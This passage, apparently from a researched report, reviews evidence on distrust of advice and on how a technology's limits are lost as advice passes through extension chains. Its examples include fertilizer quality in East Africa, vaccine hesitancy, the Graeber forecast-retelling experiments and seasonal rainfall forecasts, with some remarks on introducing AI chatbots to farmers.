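Workers also need something else to offer. After a negative malaria test, a worker still has a sick patient and no diagnosis, and it is easy to prescribe an antibiotic instead. Hopkins and colleagues point to chemist shops in Ghana that could not sell antibiotics, where customers who were refused malaria drugs got fever-reducing medicine, which is safe for most mild illnesses. Community health workers with tests referred more patients to clinics, which is also sensible, although patients do not always go. An AI tool's advice against a treatment would probably be easier to follow if the tool also suggested an alternative.

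Clear orders may also help. *Use of malaria rapid diagnostic test and anti-malarial drug prescription practices* (2024) reports that 68 percent of primary care workers in Ebonyi state, Nigeria, said they never or rarely gave malaria drugs after a negative test. In a separate survey of doctors in the state, only 27.5 percent said the same. The study attributes the difference to primary care workers following standing orders, while doctors prefer their own clinical judgement. Both figures are self-reported, so the real difference could be larger or smaller. An order also gives a worker something to point to when a patient objects, which matters if better decisions make patients less satisfied, as they did in Mali.

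Workers under strict orders will also follow the test when it is wrong. In the Kenyan example, a worker who always withheld the drug after a negative result would leave about a quarter of those children with untreated malaria. The guidelines at the time avoided this by making an exception for young children, so workers could follow the rule without working out the odds.

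## Distrust of advice and of the people who bring it

A patient who takes malaria drugs after a negative test may distrust the test, the health worker who read it, or both. The two kinds of distrust need different remedies, because evidence that the test is accurate will not persuade someone who thinks the worker is keeping the drugs for other people. A friendlier worker might ease that suspicion but would not make a poor test more accurate.

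Either kind of distrust is warranted if people are warier of a worse product or adviser, and unwarranted if they would be just as wary of a good one. Researchers can't tell from refusals alone whether the distrust is warranted. They have to measure the quality of what people are refusing, as they have done for fertilizer in East Africa.

### Bad urea in Uganda, good urea in Tanzania

Genuine urea is 46 percent nitrogen by weight, but nobody can tell by looking whether a bag contains that much. Farmers in Uganda and Tanzania suspect dealers of tampering with it.

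Ugandan farmers who distrusted the fertilizer and hybrid seed sold in shops seem to have been right. Bold, Kaizzi and colleagues (2017), in *Lemon Technologies and Adoption*, sent undercover shoppers to 129 shops in two of the main maize-growing regions and tested the 369 samples of urea they bought. The average sample was 31.8 percent nitrogen, nearly a third less than it should have been, and none met the full standard. Ninety-five percent of samples were missing between a tenth and a half of their nitrogen. Hybrid maize seed from the shops did about as well as an equal mixture of genuine hybrid and traditional seed.

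Bold and colleagues also grew maize on research stations with urea of different strengths, to estimate what the shops' products would earn a farmer. Urea and hybrid seed from the shops returned an average of 6.5 percent on the money spent, compared with 84 percent for genuine products. Loans cost 20 to 25 percent, and only about one urea sample in 11 would have returned more than 25 percent. If extra labour cost half as much as the researchers assumed, the average return would be 27 percent. But they tended their plots better than most farmers can, and if yields were a fifth lower, the average return would be a loss of 15 percent. A Ugandan farmer would usually have been right to refuse to borrow for these products.

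This distrust was justified on average, but it did not help farmers choose a shop. Prices were about the same whatever the nitrogen content, and a farmer learns little from trying a bag because harvests vary so much for other reasons. In a simulation based on the research plots, farmers who experimented soon noticed severe dilution, but at nearly all the levels of dilution found on sale, most could not be confident that anything was wrong, even after several attempts. A farmer could therefore rely on the market as a whole about as much as it deserved and still be unable to tell a better bag from a worse one.

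Michelson, Fairbairn and colleagues (2020), in *Misperceived quality*, found the opposite problem in Tanzania. They tested fertilizer from sellers in an important farming region and found that its nutrient content met industry standards. Farmers still believed that sellers adulterated it, and were willing to pay more if someone verified the quality. This seems to be partly because much of the fertilizer looked degraded and farmers took this as a sign that it lacked nutrients, much as farmers in Hunan took greener leaves as a sign of a better harvest.

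The Ugandan result may be the unusual one. *Restoring Trust* (Michelson, Magomba and Maertens, 2024) reports that less than 1 percent of the Tanzanian urea samples fell short of 46 percent nitrogen, and other laboratory studies in the region found similar results. A fault in the Ugandan tests could explain the difference, but urea that Bold and colleagues bought directly from a wholesaler tested at the full 46 percent. If shops in the two countries really do differ this much, suspicion is warranted in Uganda but not in Tanzania, and farmers in both countries have little evidence to tell them whether their own suspicion is warranted.

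### Distrust that outlasts its cause

Distrust can also outlast the good reason it began with. Between 1921 and 1956, French colonial governments sent medical teams through central African villages to treat and prevent sleeping sickness. The teams forced villagers to be examined and injected with drugs that had severe, sometimes fatal, side effects. *The Legacy of Colonial Medicine in Central Africa* (Lowes and Montero, 2021) uses 30 years of archival records from five countries to map where the teams went. Places with more exposure to the campaigns now have lower vaccination rates, and people there are less willing to consent to a blood test.

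The colonial governments did not choose villages at random, so the places they visited most could have differed in other ways. Lowes and Montero's 2018 draft reports that the mistrust was specific to medicine, which counts against some alternative explanations, such as a general lack of trust in these places.

A villager who hid from the injections acted sensibly, but a descendant who refuses a vaccine is applying that experience to a different drug, offered by different people under different rules. Lee and See would call this distrust specific because it concerns medicine rather than outsiders in general, but it isn't specific enough to distinguish a dangerous injection from a useful one.

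In Pakistan the damage was much quicker. In July 2011 the public learned that the CIA had used a vaccination campaign as cover in its hunt for Osama bin Laden. The Taliban had been trying to discredit vaccination for years, and could now cite a real case. Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann (2022), in *In Vaccines We Trust?*, compared children born before and after the disclosure, in districts with more and less support for Islamist groups. They expected parents in the districts with more support to be more likely to believe the Taliban, and estimated that the events reduced vaccination rates by 23 to 39 percent. The estimate combines the effects of the ruse and the propaganda about it. It would also miss any decline common to all districts, because the method relies on differences between them.

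Pakistani parents had learned something true and alarming about the people behind one vaccination campaign, but nothing about whether vaccines work. A parent could reasonably have become suspicious of vaccinators and still wanted the vaccine, but a family that won't open the door to a vaccinator is also refusing the vaccine.

Extension agents who introduce AI tools run a similar risk. If farmers believed a chatbot was passing their questions to a tax office or a pesticide company, they might also stop listening to the agent's advice about maize.

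### What trust in an agent does for learning

Fruit farmers in the Ecuadorian Amazon already had suspicions of this kind. They grow naranjilla, which is used mainly for juice and suffers badly from pests. Some thought that the technicians who visited them were promoting products for personal gain, looking for votes, or protecting the environment at the expense of the harvest. Buck (2011), in *Essays on Water Resource Economics and Agricultural Extension*, tested whether such doubts affect what farmers learn. (Buck also published the study with Jeffrey Alwang.)

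The 140 farmers played a game for money that measured whom they trusted. Each farmer received some money and could send part of it to an anonymous partner. The researchers tripled the amount sent, and the partner could return all, some or none of it. Each farmer played once with another farmer and once with a technician. Sending more to the technician suggests more trust in technicians' motives. The game doesn't measure trust in their competence, which Buck assumed was about the same for everyone.

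Half the farmers attended a technician's training session before playing the game and taking an exam, and the other half did both before the training. The two halves played the game much alike, which suggests that the session did not change how much farmers trusted technicians. The exam had 24 yes-or-no questions about four common farm chemicals. Trained farmers scored 49.7 percent on average and untrained farmers 46.5 percent, a difference that could easily be chance, and either group could have done as well by guessing. But the training's effect on scores was about 15 percentage points larger for farmers who trusted technicians more than their neighbours. Among farmers who had not yet had the training, those with more trust in technicians did no better on the exam, so they had not known more to begin with.

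The effect is large, but the study was small, and only about 20 of the trained farmers trusted technicians more than other farmers. The exam also marked answers as correct if they agreed with the training, so a farmer who listened carefully and concluded that the technician was wrong about a pesticide would have lost marks. The score therefore reflects both what farmers learned and whether they believed it.

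A newer experiment suggests a smaller effect. Ngoma, Mulungu and colleagues (2024), in *Does trust in the extension source improve learning outcomes?*, used a similar game in Malawi, Zambia and Zimbabwe and randomly assigned farmers to different kinds of trainer. Trust in public agents and in farmer trainers raised test scores by 3 points. The kind of trainer mattered more. Across the three countries, public agents raised scores by 9 points and farmer trainers lowered them by 11, but in Zambia farmer trainers raised them by 19. A programme that chose trainers by trust alone could therefore choose poor teachers.

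It is also unclear how trust helps. Buck proposes that farmers put more effort into learning from someone whose motives they trust. In a randomized training experiment in Ethiopia, Mesfin, Tessema and colleagues found that trust and effort both affected how much farmers learned, and that farmers learned more from extension agents than from model farmers. But they found no evidence that farmers tried harder with the agents. The agents may have taught better, or farmers may have been more willing to accept what the agents told them.

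### Whether people check a trusted agent less

If trust works partly through acceptance, it could also lead people to accept mistakes. Buck's experiment could not detect this, because it never counted an answer that matched the technician's as wrong. To test it directly, researchers could include some advice they know is bad in what trusted and less trusted agents tell farmers, then compare how much of it farmers catch from each group. Farmers might not catch less of it from the agents they trust. In an automation experiment that Lee and See cite, people who scored as more complacent about automation caught more of its failures.

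Checking less can also be sensible. Suppose checking a piece of advice takes 100 shillings' worth of a farmer's time and reveals any mistake, and a missed mistake costs 1,000 shillings. If an agent's advice is wrong 5 percent of the time, following it unchecked costs an average of 50 shillings, which is less than the cost of checking.

Suppose the agent starts reading out answers from a chatbot that is wrong 20 percent of the time. Following those answers unchecked costs an average of 200 shillings, so the farmer should check every one. But the agent reads them in the same familiar voice, and the farmer sees no reason to change a habit that has worked well for years. The agent could reduce this risk by telling the farmer which answers come from the chatbot and which come from the agent's own experience.

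### Giving people better grounds for trust

After finding that Tanzanian farmers distrusted good urea, Michelson and colleagues tried telling them that it was good. For the *Restoring Trust* trial, they randomly chose half of the markets in the Morogoro region. Dealers there received posters and pamphlets explaining that urea tested in their market was good, and farmers in nearby villages heard the same at meetings. The researchers worked with Sokoine University of Agriculture, a well-trusted local institution, because they expected it to matter who delivered the message.

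At the start, 77 percent of farmers had some concern about the quality of urea. The campaign reduced the average level of concern by 30 percent. It reduced the share of farmers with any concern by only 12 percent, so most probably still had some doubts. The share of farmers using urea rose by 10 percentage points, largely because of new users. Maize yields did not rise significantly, perhaps because urea use increased by an average of only 5.6 kilograms per acre.

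The campaign was able to correct a false belief because someone had tested the fertilizer first. In the Ugandan shops, the same posters would have persuaded farmers to buy diluted urea. The trial also cannot show whether farmers would have responded as readily to a warning, because those in Morogoro received only good news.

This kind of reassurance can go out of date. The researchers identified 430 dealers but could interview only 232 of them both at the start of the study and at its end a year later, mainly because shops had opened, closed or moved. Naugler (2026), in *Firm turnover under asymmetric information*, reports that Tanzanian farmers with a regular dealer expect newcomers to sell worse products. That caution is reasonable where quality varies, but it can hurt farmers if the new shop's urea is as good as the old one's. An AI tool can change as much as a shop does, and the change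 may be harder to notice because an updated chatbot may look the same as before.

Ratings can do more than general reassurance because they distinguish one provider from another. *No bulls* (Hasanain, Khan and Rezaee, 2023) tested ratings with farmers in Punjab, Pakistan, who pay veterinarians to inseminate their livestock. Even a good vet often fails, so one farmer's experience is a poor guide. If one vet succeeds with 70 percent of cows and another with 50 percent, a farmer who tries each on three cows has only a 54 percent chance of seeing the better vet succeed more often. With 100 results for each vet, the chance is over 99 percent.

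The researchers collected vets' insemination success rates and prices from many farmers and gave the information to a randomly chosen group. In a 2022 version of the paper, Hasanain and colleagues report that these farmers had 25 percent higher insemination success than the control group and paid no more. Surprisingly, the farmers had kept their existing vets, who put in more effort. According to J-PAL's *The Effects of Crowdsourced Information Sharing on Farmers and Agricultural Markets*, the information gave farmers more bargaining power, and there was some sign that those whose vet was worse than they had thought negotiated lower prices.

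So the ratings worked by making the vets more trustworthy, not by moving farmers' trust from bad vets to good ones. Showing farmers a chatbot's record won't make the chatbot try harder, though it might motivate the developer to improve it. Ratings also need an outcome that farmers can recognise. A farmer can tell whether a cow is pregnant, but one who gets a mediocre harvest after following a chatbot's fertilizer advice can't easily tell whether the advice or the rain caused it.

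Confidence and quality also rose together in Sierra Leone. Before the 2014 Ebola outbreak, researchers randomly assigned government clinics to one of two programmes meant to make staff more accountable, or to neither. Local communities monitored the clinics in one programme, and staff could win awards in the other. The sample covered 254 clinics in four districts, according to Innovations for Poverty Action, which carried out the research. In *Building Resilient Health Systems*, Christensen, Dube and colleagues (2021) found that the programmes increased reporting of Ebola cases by 62 percent during the outbreak and significantly reduced deaths from the disease.

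The rise in reported cases probably means that more sick people came forward rather than that more people fell sick, since deaths fell and other evidence pointed to greater confidence in the clinics. Christensen and colleagues report that both programmes improved people's opinion of the care. That confidence had some basis, since health outcomes also improved under community monitoring, which suggests that the care itself had become better. The awards may have improved the clinics' reputation more than their care.

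In both trials, the vets and clinics gained when people got a way to find out how well they were doing, or some influence over them, not through a campaign asking people to trust them. For AI tools, the nearest equivalent would be a public record of how often each tool's advice proved right for a given crop and district.

### How farmers compare AI with human advisers

Farmers in rich countries often prefer advice from a person to advice from a computer. *Are Farmers Algorithm-Averse?* surveyed a representative sample of 250 German farmers about tools that advise on spraying wheat with fungicide. It compared their willingness to use and pay for such a tool when the advice came from AI and when it came from a human adviser. Algorithm aversion, a reluctance to accept a computer's recommendations even when they are better than a person's, was an important factor in their decisions. University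 of Nebraska-Lincoln's *Can AI Improve Farm Decision-Making?* also notes that many producers prefer human specialists even when automated tools give accurate recommendations.

Kenyan users of FarmerChat seem much less reluctant. 60 Decibels' *Smallholder farmers are following AI recommendations* reports on a survey of 450 of them, most of whom were new to digital advice and trusted what the chatbot told them. Digital Green, which makes FarmerChat, was a partner in the survey, and farmers who distrust a chatbot are unlikely to use it. The choices also differed, since the German farmers were comparing AI with a human adviser, while for many Kenyan farmers the realistic alternative may be no adviser.

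The University of Vermont describes an experiment in which American crop advisers, choosing between hypothetical AI systems, preferred those that support their judgement to those that replace it. The advisers have an interest in that answer, since a system that replaced their judgement might also replace them. They may still be right, because an adviser who has walked the field can have information that the system lacks.

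These surveys record what people prefer or say they trust, so they cannot show whether the preference is warranted. Whether the German farmers are right to be reluctant depends on whether the AI would give better or worse advice for their fields. To find out, researchers would have to offer farmers advice from both sources, with known error rates, and record which advice they followed.

Reluctance may also fade with use. In the Gujarat trial, farmers' trust in phone advice rose substantially within two years. However, that service connected farmers with human agronomists, and a chatbot that made frequent mistakes might rightly lose farmers' trust over the same period.

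IFPRI, the food policy institute, calls a lack of trust a key barrier to the adoption of generative AI in extension, and points to lead farmers, farmer groups and field schools as ways to build trust. These networks could bring in more users, but some of the distrust they would remove may be useful. A farmer who won't spray until an agent has confirmed the chatbot's dose may adopt the tool more slowly, but is less likely to ruin a crop.

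## How a technology's limits are lost as advice is passed on

A farmer who waits for an agent to confirm a dose recommended by a chatbot is relying on the agent to know where the chatbot goes wrong. Someone must have told the agent, and the agent must remember to tell the farmer. If the advice goes through a lead farmer, that person may also fail to pass the warning on. Research on transmission chains suggests that warnings are often lost this way, although most of it tracks instructions or forecasts rather than warnings.

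### Six questions about pit planting

Niu and Ragasa (2017), in *Limited Attention and Information Loss in the Lab-to-Farm Knowledge Chain*, compared what people at each link of the chain in Malawi knew about pit planting. Surveyors asked agents, lead farmers and other farmers the same six questions, and counted an answer as correct if it matched the researchers' advice.

| Question | Correct answer |
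|---|---|
| How wide is the pit? | 15 to 50 centimetres |
| How deep is it? | 5 to 15 centimetres |
| How far apart are the pits? | 50 to 100 centimetres |
| What pattern do they follow? | Straight rows or the contour of the land |
| Does fertilizer go in the pits? | Yes |
| Which kind? | Organic |

Extension agents answered an average of 4.35 of six questions correctly, and none got all six right, according to a conference version of the study, *Selective Attention and Information Loss in the Lab-to-Farm Knowledge Chain*. Lead farmers in the same areas averaged 3.79 and other farmers 3.69. The difference between the two groups of farmers was not significant.

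The 2017 paper placed most of the loss between agents and lead farmers. The 2018 journal article adds a large loss one step earlier, between researchers and agents. Researchers would score six by definition, so agents were already missing 1.65 answers. That is about three times the further drop of 0.56 between agents and lead farmers, so better training for lead farmers would not reduce the larger gap.

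Some of that first gap may reflect disagreement rather than ignorance. Many organisations give farming advice in Malawi and nobody certifies it, so an agent who got the width "wrong" may have been repeating another organisation's instructions. Niu and Ragasa also considered whether agents were adapting the method to local conditions. If they were, answers should have been similar within a community and different between communities, but only seven of 268 communities stood out.

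Agents did not seem to realise how much they were missing. They rated pit planting the hardest technology they promoted, but gave it only 2.5 out of 10 for difficulty.

The small gap between lead farmers and their neighbours is less reassuring than it looks, because the averages include only people who had heard of pit planting. Nationally, 26 percent of farmers had heard of it. If the rest were scored as zero, the average farmer would know roughly one answer in six. Some of those who knew the method may have learned it directly from an agent, so their scores don't measure what lead farmers passed on.

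The study is observational and compares people at different links in the chain at one time, without following a message from one link to the next. It also measures knowledge of technical details, not of limits, since none of the six questions asks where pit planting is a bad idea or how often it fails. But if a third of a lead farmer's basic instructions are missing or wrong, it would be optimistic to assume that the limits are passed on more reliably.

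### What learners notice

Farmers who had received an agent's advice on pit planting knew more about it overall, but the improvement was clear for only one of the six details, the distance between pits. They most often missed the width and the pattern. Niu and Ragasa explain this with the theory in *Learning Through Noticing* (Hanna, Mullainathan and Schwartzstein, 2014) that people learn only about the details they have decided to watch.

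In the theory, many details might affect a farmer's harvest. Watching each one takes effort, so the farmer watches only those that seem likely enough to matter. Suppose tracking one detail takes effort worth 200 shillings, and getting it right would add 3,000 shillings to the harvest if it matters. A farmer who sees a 5 percent chance that it matters expects to gain 150 shillings and sensibly ignores it. But without a record of how the detail varied, the farmer won't see the evidence if it does matter. The mistake can last for decades, and the loss can be far larger than the effort needed to avoid it.

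Hanna and colleagues tested this with seaweed farmers in Indonesia, who cut raw seaweed into pieces called pods and tie them to lines in the sea. The farmers had an average of 18 years' experience, according to J-PAL's *The Impact of Information Provision on Farmer Decision Making in Indonesia*. Almost all had an opinion about the best distance between pods, but about 85 percent did not know the size of their pods and would not guess the best size.

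The researchers then ran trials on the farmers' own plots and found that most farmers already used the best spacing, a factor they had noticed. They had not noticed pod size, and in the trials that varied pod weight, moving from the average size to the best one would have raised income by an estimated 38 percent.

Farmers helped to plant, weigh and harvest the seaweed in the trials, but they changed how they worked only after the researchers gave them a summary of the results by pod size. Farmers in one group then reported using pods about 7 percent larger than a comparison group did. The summary came with a recommendation, so some farmers may have followed the advice without seeing the pattern in the results.

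A technology's limits are easy to overlook in the same way. A lead farmer with well-drained land has little reason to remember that a method fails on wet fields. But that farmer may be the only source of advice for a neighbour whose field floods. An agent who uses a chatbot every day may have seen dozens of its mistakes without noticing that most were about pesticide doses. The agent might learn more from a list of those mistakes, sorted by type of question, than from another month of use.

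### When the lesson is a judgement

Farmer field schools in Indonesia taught skills that are harder to pass on than the dimensions of a pit. Over 8 to 12 weeks, rice farmers learned to inspect their fields, tell harmful insects from useful ones, and control pests with less pesticide. The programme trained only some farmers in each village and relied on them to teach the rest. By 1999 more than 500,000 farmers had attended.

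In *The Acquisition and Diffusion of Knowledge*, Feder, Quizon and Murgai (2004) found that graduates of farmer field schools learned modestly more about pest management, but their neighbours made no significant gain. The knowledge was worth passing on, because farmers who knew more used less pesticide.

*Sending Farmers Back to School* (2003), by the same researchers, used surveys from 1991 and 1999 to compare yields and pesticide use among 112 households of graduates, 156 other households in the same villages, and 52 in villages without a school. Neither graduates nor their neighbours had significantly higher yields or lower pesticide use than the households in villages without a school. The two papers are compatible if the graduates' gain in knowledge was too small to produce a measurable change in spraying.

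This evidence has weaknesses: officials chose the villages and participants, and the comparison group came from only five villages. Van den Berg and Jiggins challenged the validity of both papers in 2007, and Feder, Murgai and Quizon replied in 2008. But the result agrees with the Mozambique trial, in which trained contact farmers changed their practices and their neighbours mostly did not.

Feder and colleagues suggest that complex decision-making may be hard to teach in casual conversation. A neighbour can see that a graduate has not sprayed, but not that the graduate counted insects before deciding. Choosing the right teacher may help a little. In *The Role of Opinion Leaders in the Diffusion of New Knowledge*, Feder and Savastano found that pest-management knowledge in Indonesia spread best from opinion leaders who were somewhat, but not too far, above their followers.

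### What a retelling keeps and what it drops

The extension studies do not separate a piece of advice from the information about how far to trust it. Graeber, Noy and Roth (2025), in *The Transmission of Reliable and Unreliable Information*, did this in online experiments with more than 5,000 people. The main one worked as follows:

1. A participant heard two spoken forecasts of about a minute each, one about house prices in an unnamed American city and one about the revenue of an unnamed retailer.
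2. Each forecast predicted either faster or slower growth, and sounded either reliable or unreliable. In some recordings, the reliable speaker was fluent and cited good sources, while the unreliable one hesitated and admitted to having no expertise. In others, only a few words changed, such as "definitely" to "possibly".
3. The participant recorded both forecasts in their own words for somebody else. One in ten could win $20, with better odds the more closely the retelling changed listeners' beliefs in the way the original did.
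4. New listeners heard either an original or a retelling. They reported what they thought the speaker had predicted, how reliable the prediction was, and what they now expected to happen themselves.

To measure the loss, Graeber and colleagues checked how well listeners could still tell the different versions apart. People who heard the originals rated the reliable forecasts 1.18 standard deviations more reliable than the unreliable ones. Among people who heard a retelling, the difference was 0.12, so about 90 percent of the information about reliability had gone. For the claim itself, the difference between the two predictions fell from 1.37 to 0.88 standard deviations, a loss of about a third. (A 2026 version of the paper describes the loss of reliability more cautiously, as "more than twice" the loss of the claim.)

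Nearly all the retellings mentioned the prediction, but only 30 to 45 percent contained anything about its reliability, even counting words like "might". People who spoke for longer mostly gave more of the forecaster's arguments, so lack of time was not the reason. Retellings that did mention reliability usually left out many of the original cues about it.

Using numbers did not prevent the loss of information about reliability. In another experiment, the speaker predicted, for example, that revenue growth would fall by about 8 percent, and claimed to be either 90 percent or 10 percent confident. About 45 percent of participants repeated the predicted figure and 25 percent repeated the confidence figure. Less of the claim was lost than before, an estimated 13 percent, but 89 percent of the information about its reliability was still lost.

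### Why people leave reliability out

The participants remembered how reliable the forecasts were. When the researchers asked them after they had finished recording, they distinguished reliable from unreliable forecasts as well as people who had just heard the originals did. They also thought that reliability mattered almost as much as the prediction for winning the bonus, and they did not find it harder to convey. When offered a choice, 62 percent preferred to be paid for passing on reliability rather than the prediction, and virtually everyone then passed on whichever they had chosen.

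Graeber and colleagues conclude that reliability did not come to mind while people were speaking. One reason they suggest is that people are not used to being asked about it. In a large collection of recorded British conversations, a language model found 19,863 questions about things the other person could know only second-hand, and just two of them asked how certain or reliable the answer was. When a question contained a word that hinted at doubt, the answer was more likely to contain one too.

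The other reason is that expressions of confidence or doubt are hard to tell apart in memory. People can say "maybe" or "I'm quite sure" about any subject, so these phrases are easier to confuse than an argument about building permits, which belongs to one forecast. In the recordings, statements about reliability were about 40 percent more alike in meaning than statements about the facts.

If this is right, the wording of a technology's limits could matter a great deal. A lead farmer could easily leave out "AI can make mistakes", which is as generic as "maybe", but "It gets the dose wrong for cassava" is specific enough to remember and repeat. The forecasts in these experiments came with an overall level of confidence, not with specific conditions such as "only on well-drained soil". Conditions like that might be passed on more often than the 90 percent loss suggests.

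Farmers could also learn to ask for the missing information. The question "How often is it wrong?" is quick to teach, and it would prompt the agent when the answer is useful.

### Paying people and reminding them

Paying people explicitly to convey how reliable a prediction was helped only a little. In one version of the experiment, evaluators scored each retelling separately on how accurately it conveyed the prediction and its reliability, and participants knew that both scores counted. Their retellings still lost 65 percent of the information about reliability and 40 percent of the information about the prediction itself. A bonus for agents who teach AI's limits might therefore help less than hoped, even if the agents wanted to earn it.

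Graeber and colleagues saw a larger effect when they kept the payment and added a reminder in large red type to the recording screen that told participants to pass on both the prediction and its reliability. Participants also had to tick both as things they needed to convey just before recording, and they had earlier answered extra questions about the task. The share of retellings that mentioned reliability rose to nearly 80 percent, and the loss of reliability fell to 39 percent.

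The reminder eliminated the gap between the two kinds of loss, partly because the loss of the claim rose from 40 to 53 percent. That rise may have happened because people who talked more about reliability talked less about the prediction. Listeners now judged unreliable forecasts correctly but still underrated reliable ones. A lesson that dwells on AI's mistakes could also make people doubt its good answers.

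The experiments tested only one retelling, and most extension chains have several. If every retelling lost the same share, this much of the original information would remain:

| Retellings | Claim, no reminder | Reliability, no reminder | Claim, with reminder | Reliability, with reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66% | 10% | 47% | 61% |
| 2 | 44% | 1% | 22% | 37% |
| 3 | 29% | 0.1% | 10% | 23% |

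These figures are illustrative and don't predict what would happen in extension. The participants were strangers who heard each message once and had no stake in it, while an agent may repeat the same advice for years and demonstrate it in a field. Still, the table shows that a reminder at every link is an incomplete remedy, because after three retellings more of the warning would get through but only about a third as much of the advice as without reminders.

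Avoiding retelling altogether would be safer. Niu and Ragasa suggest giving farmers a one-page handout or a short video with a checklist of the details people usually miss. The last farmer in the chain would then receive the same words as the first. However, Niu and Ragasa did not test either option, and a handout helps only those who can read it.

### How one loss can cause two mistakes

Retelling made reliable forecasts seem less reliable than they were, and unreliable ones seem more reliable. The average perceived reliability stayed about the same, so people did not become more sceptical in general.

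Losing this uncertainty as advice is passed on can lead to both over-adoption and distrust. Suppose a research station is 90 percent sure that a new seed will suit a district and 30 percent sure about a new pesticide. By the time the advice reaches a farmer, both messages have become "they say it works", and the farmer gives each product a 60 percent chance. If the products are cheap enough to be worth trying above 50 percent, the farmer buys both and wastes money on the pesticide. If they are expensive and worth trying only above 70 percent, the farmer buys neither and misses out on the seed. In both cases, a farmer who had heard the station's estimates would have bought only the seed.

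Either way, the farmer cannot tell the two products apart, because the information needed to do so was lost on its way from the research station.

The experiment provides better evidence for the second mistake than for the first. People who heard the original forecasts changed their expectations about twice as much after a reliable forecast as after an unreliable one, while people who heard retellings changed theirs about equally after either. This was because retelling cut the influence of reliable forecasts by about half but left that of unreliable ones about the same. Unreliable forecasts kept their influence because listeners trusted them more than they should have but were also less clear about what the forecasts predicted.

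In the experiment, listeners overreacted to unreliable forecasts when the person retelling them left out how reliable they were. This mistake may be more common in extension. Bad advice gains influence when people pass on a claim without the doubts about it, and extension services work hard to get the claim across. A message such as "plant in rows" is short, and agents repeat it every season, so a farmer is unlikely to misunderstand what it recommends. Ethiopia's campaign for row planting may have worked like this, although nobody recorded what each person passing on the advice said.

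### A spoon that carries the dose

Field trials had shown that half a teaspoon of top-dressing fertilizer, which farmers apply while the crop is growing, was the most profitable dose for each maize plant. In *Blue Spoons*, Chandrasekhar, Duflo and colleagues (2022) gave farmers in Kenya a half-teaspoon measure with a blue handle, so that the dose didn't depend on people repeating a number.

J-PAL's *Overcoming Barriers to Fertilizer Use in Kenya* describes a trial of 26,856 farmers around 184 primary schools. A random 15 percent of farmers at each school received a spoon, attended a meeting about the returns to using the amount of fertilizer it measured, and got ten information sheets to share. The researchers also assigned whole schools to discussion groups, discount coupons for fertilizer, both, or neither.

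Farmers who received spoons were 10 percentage points more likely to know the right dose, and 12 points more likely to have talked about top-dressing in the previous year. The knowledge also reached people outside the programme. Among farmers who knew someone with a spoon from the trial, 21 percent could name the right dose and 25 percent owned a spoon. Among farmers who didn't, the figures were 11 percent and 12 percent.

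Most of the friends still could not name the dose, but those with a spoon could fill it to measure the right amount. They could also give the spoon to a neighbour without having to explain the dose. The meeting and the information sheets may have contributed to these results, since the same farmers received all three.

The discussion groups had no effect on fertilizer use, and their members became less likely to talk about top-dressing. Chandrasekhar and colleagues think farmers were afraid of becoming known for passing on false information. The World Bank's *Too spooked to talk?* explains that some farmers worry about their reputation and keep quiet unless they are sure, while others share whatever they hear. The careful ones have more to lose in front of a larger audience, so they say even less. But they can safely recommend a spoon that comes with clear instructions.

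Graeber and colleagues' participants could not stay silent, because they had to record a message. In a village, people may leave out their doubts when they speak, and those with the most doubts may not speak at all. If so, neighbours would hear about a new chatbot mainly from its least careful users. The Kenyan trial did not test this directly, but the researchers' model suggests it.

The blue spoon shows farmers how much fertilizer to give each plant, half a teaspoon, but not whether the field needs any. The leaf colour chart is a better model for teaching selective use, because a dark leaf means the crop needs no fertilizer. For an AI tool, the nearest equivalent might be a printed card listing the questions farmers should take to an agent instead of the tool. Agents could pass the card on without having to remember the list.

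### Following the limits themselves

None of these extension studies tracked what happened to a technology's stated limits as advice passed from person to person. Niu and Ragasa tracked instructions, Feder and colleagues tracked knowledge of pest management, and the Kenyan researchers tracked a dose. Graeber and colleagues did track information about reliability, but among Americans talking about house prices and a retailer.

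An experiment with potato farmers in Peru comes closest. In *The Role of Active Discussion in Learning about Uncertain Technologies* (Chakraborty, Escobal and colleagues, 2024), farmers considered five ways of dealing with late blight, a disease that destroys potatoes. These included crop rotation, spraying and doing nothing. For each, farmers rated the chance of losing the crop as small, about even or large, or said they could not narrow it down to one of these. Half then discussed the methods while the other half listened.

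The discussion did not help farmers learn from each other how uncertain each method was. If anything, those who had been unable to narrow down the risks became more settled in that view. No expert had given the farmers a message to pass on, so this was not a transmission chain. The researchers also paid them for matching another participant's answers after the discussion, not for being right. Still, the result suggests that farmers who discuss a technology will not necessarily work out its risks together.

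A simple study could fill this gap. Surveyors in Malawi could add three questions to the six about pit planting: where should a farmer not dig pits, how often do pits fail to raise the harvest, and for whom is the extra work not worth it? By asking the same questions at each step as the advice is passed on, researchers could see where each limit is lost. They could then randomly assign agents to receive a handout, a reminder or nothing. The programmes that plan to teach AI through extension could run a similar check from the start by asking agents and the people they teach to name two kinds of question that the tool gets wrong.

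## Whether people act on uncertainty when it is explained to them

A farmer who hears how often advice is wrong still has to decide what to do about it. Weather forecasts are the best test of whether people use this information, because forecasters can compare years of predictions with actual rainfall and tell farmers how often the predictions were right. Extension agents have been explaining seasonal forecasts to farmers for more than twenty years, and AI models now produce some of the forecasts.

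### From a forecast to a planting decision

A seasonal forecast predicts months ahead how wet a season will be. Forecasters usually sort past seasons into three equal groups (below normal, near normal and above normal) and estimate the chance that the next season will belong to each. Without a forecast, each chance is about 33 percent. El Niño, a warming of the Pacific, often brings drought to southern Africa. During a strong El Niño in September 1997, forecasters gave Zimbabwe a 50 percent chance of below-normal rain, 35 percent of near-normal and 15 percent of above-normal.

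Anthony Patt, who later ran experiments with Zimbabwean farmers, describes what followed in an article published by Tudor Rose. The media announced the "mother of all El Niños" and predicted catastrophic crop failures. Many farmers planted only a small part of their land, some by choice and some because they could not get credit. Rainfall was near normal, and people accused the weather service of misleading them. Journalists had left out the forecast's uncertainty, as people usually do when they retell a forecast. One season was not enough to show that the forecasters were wrong, because something with a 35 percent chance should happen about one year in three.

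A game that Patt's team played with farmers shows what a sensible farmer could have done with the real forecast. Maize earns 5 Zimbabwe dollars if the rains are good and nothing in a drought. Millet, which is hardier, earns 3 in good rains and 2 in a drought. If p is the chance of good rains, the average earnings are:

Maize: 5p

Millet: 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p

The two are equal when p is 50 percent. Above that, maize earns more on average, and below it millet does. If near-normal and above-normal rain both count as good, the choices in 1997 looked like this:

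| What the farmer believes | Chance of good rains | Maize, average | Millet, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No forecast | 67% | 3.33 | 2.67 |
| The forecast | 50% | 2.50 | 2.50 |
| Drought is certain | 0% | 0 | 2.00 |

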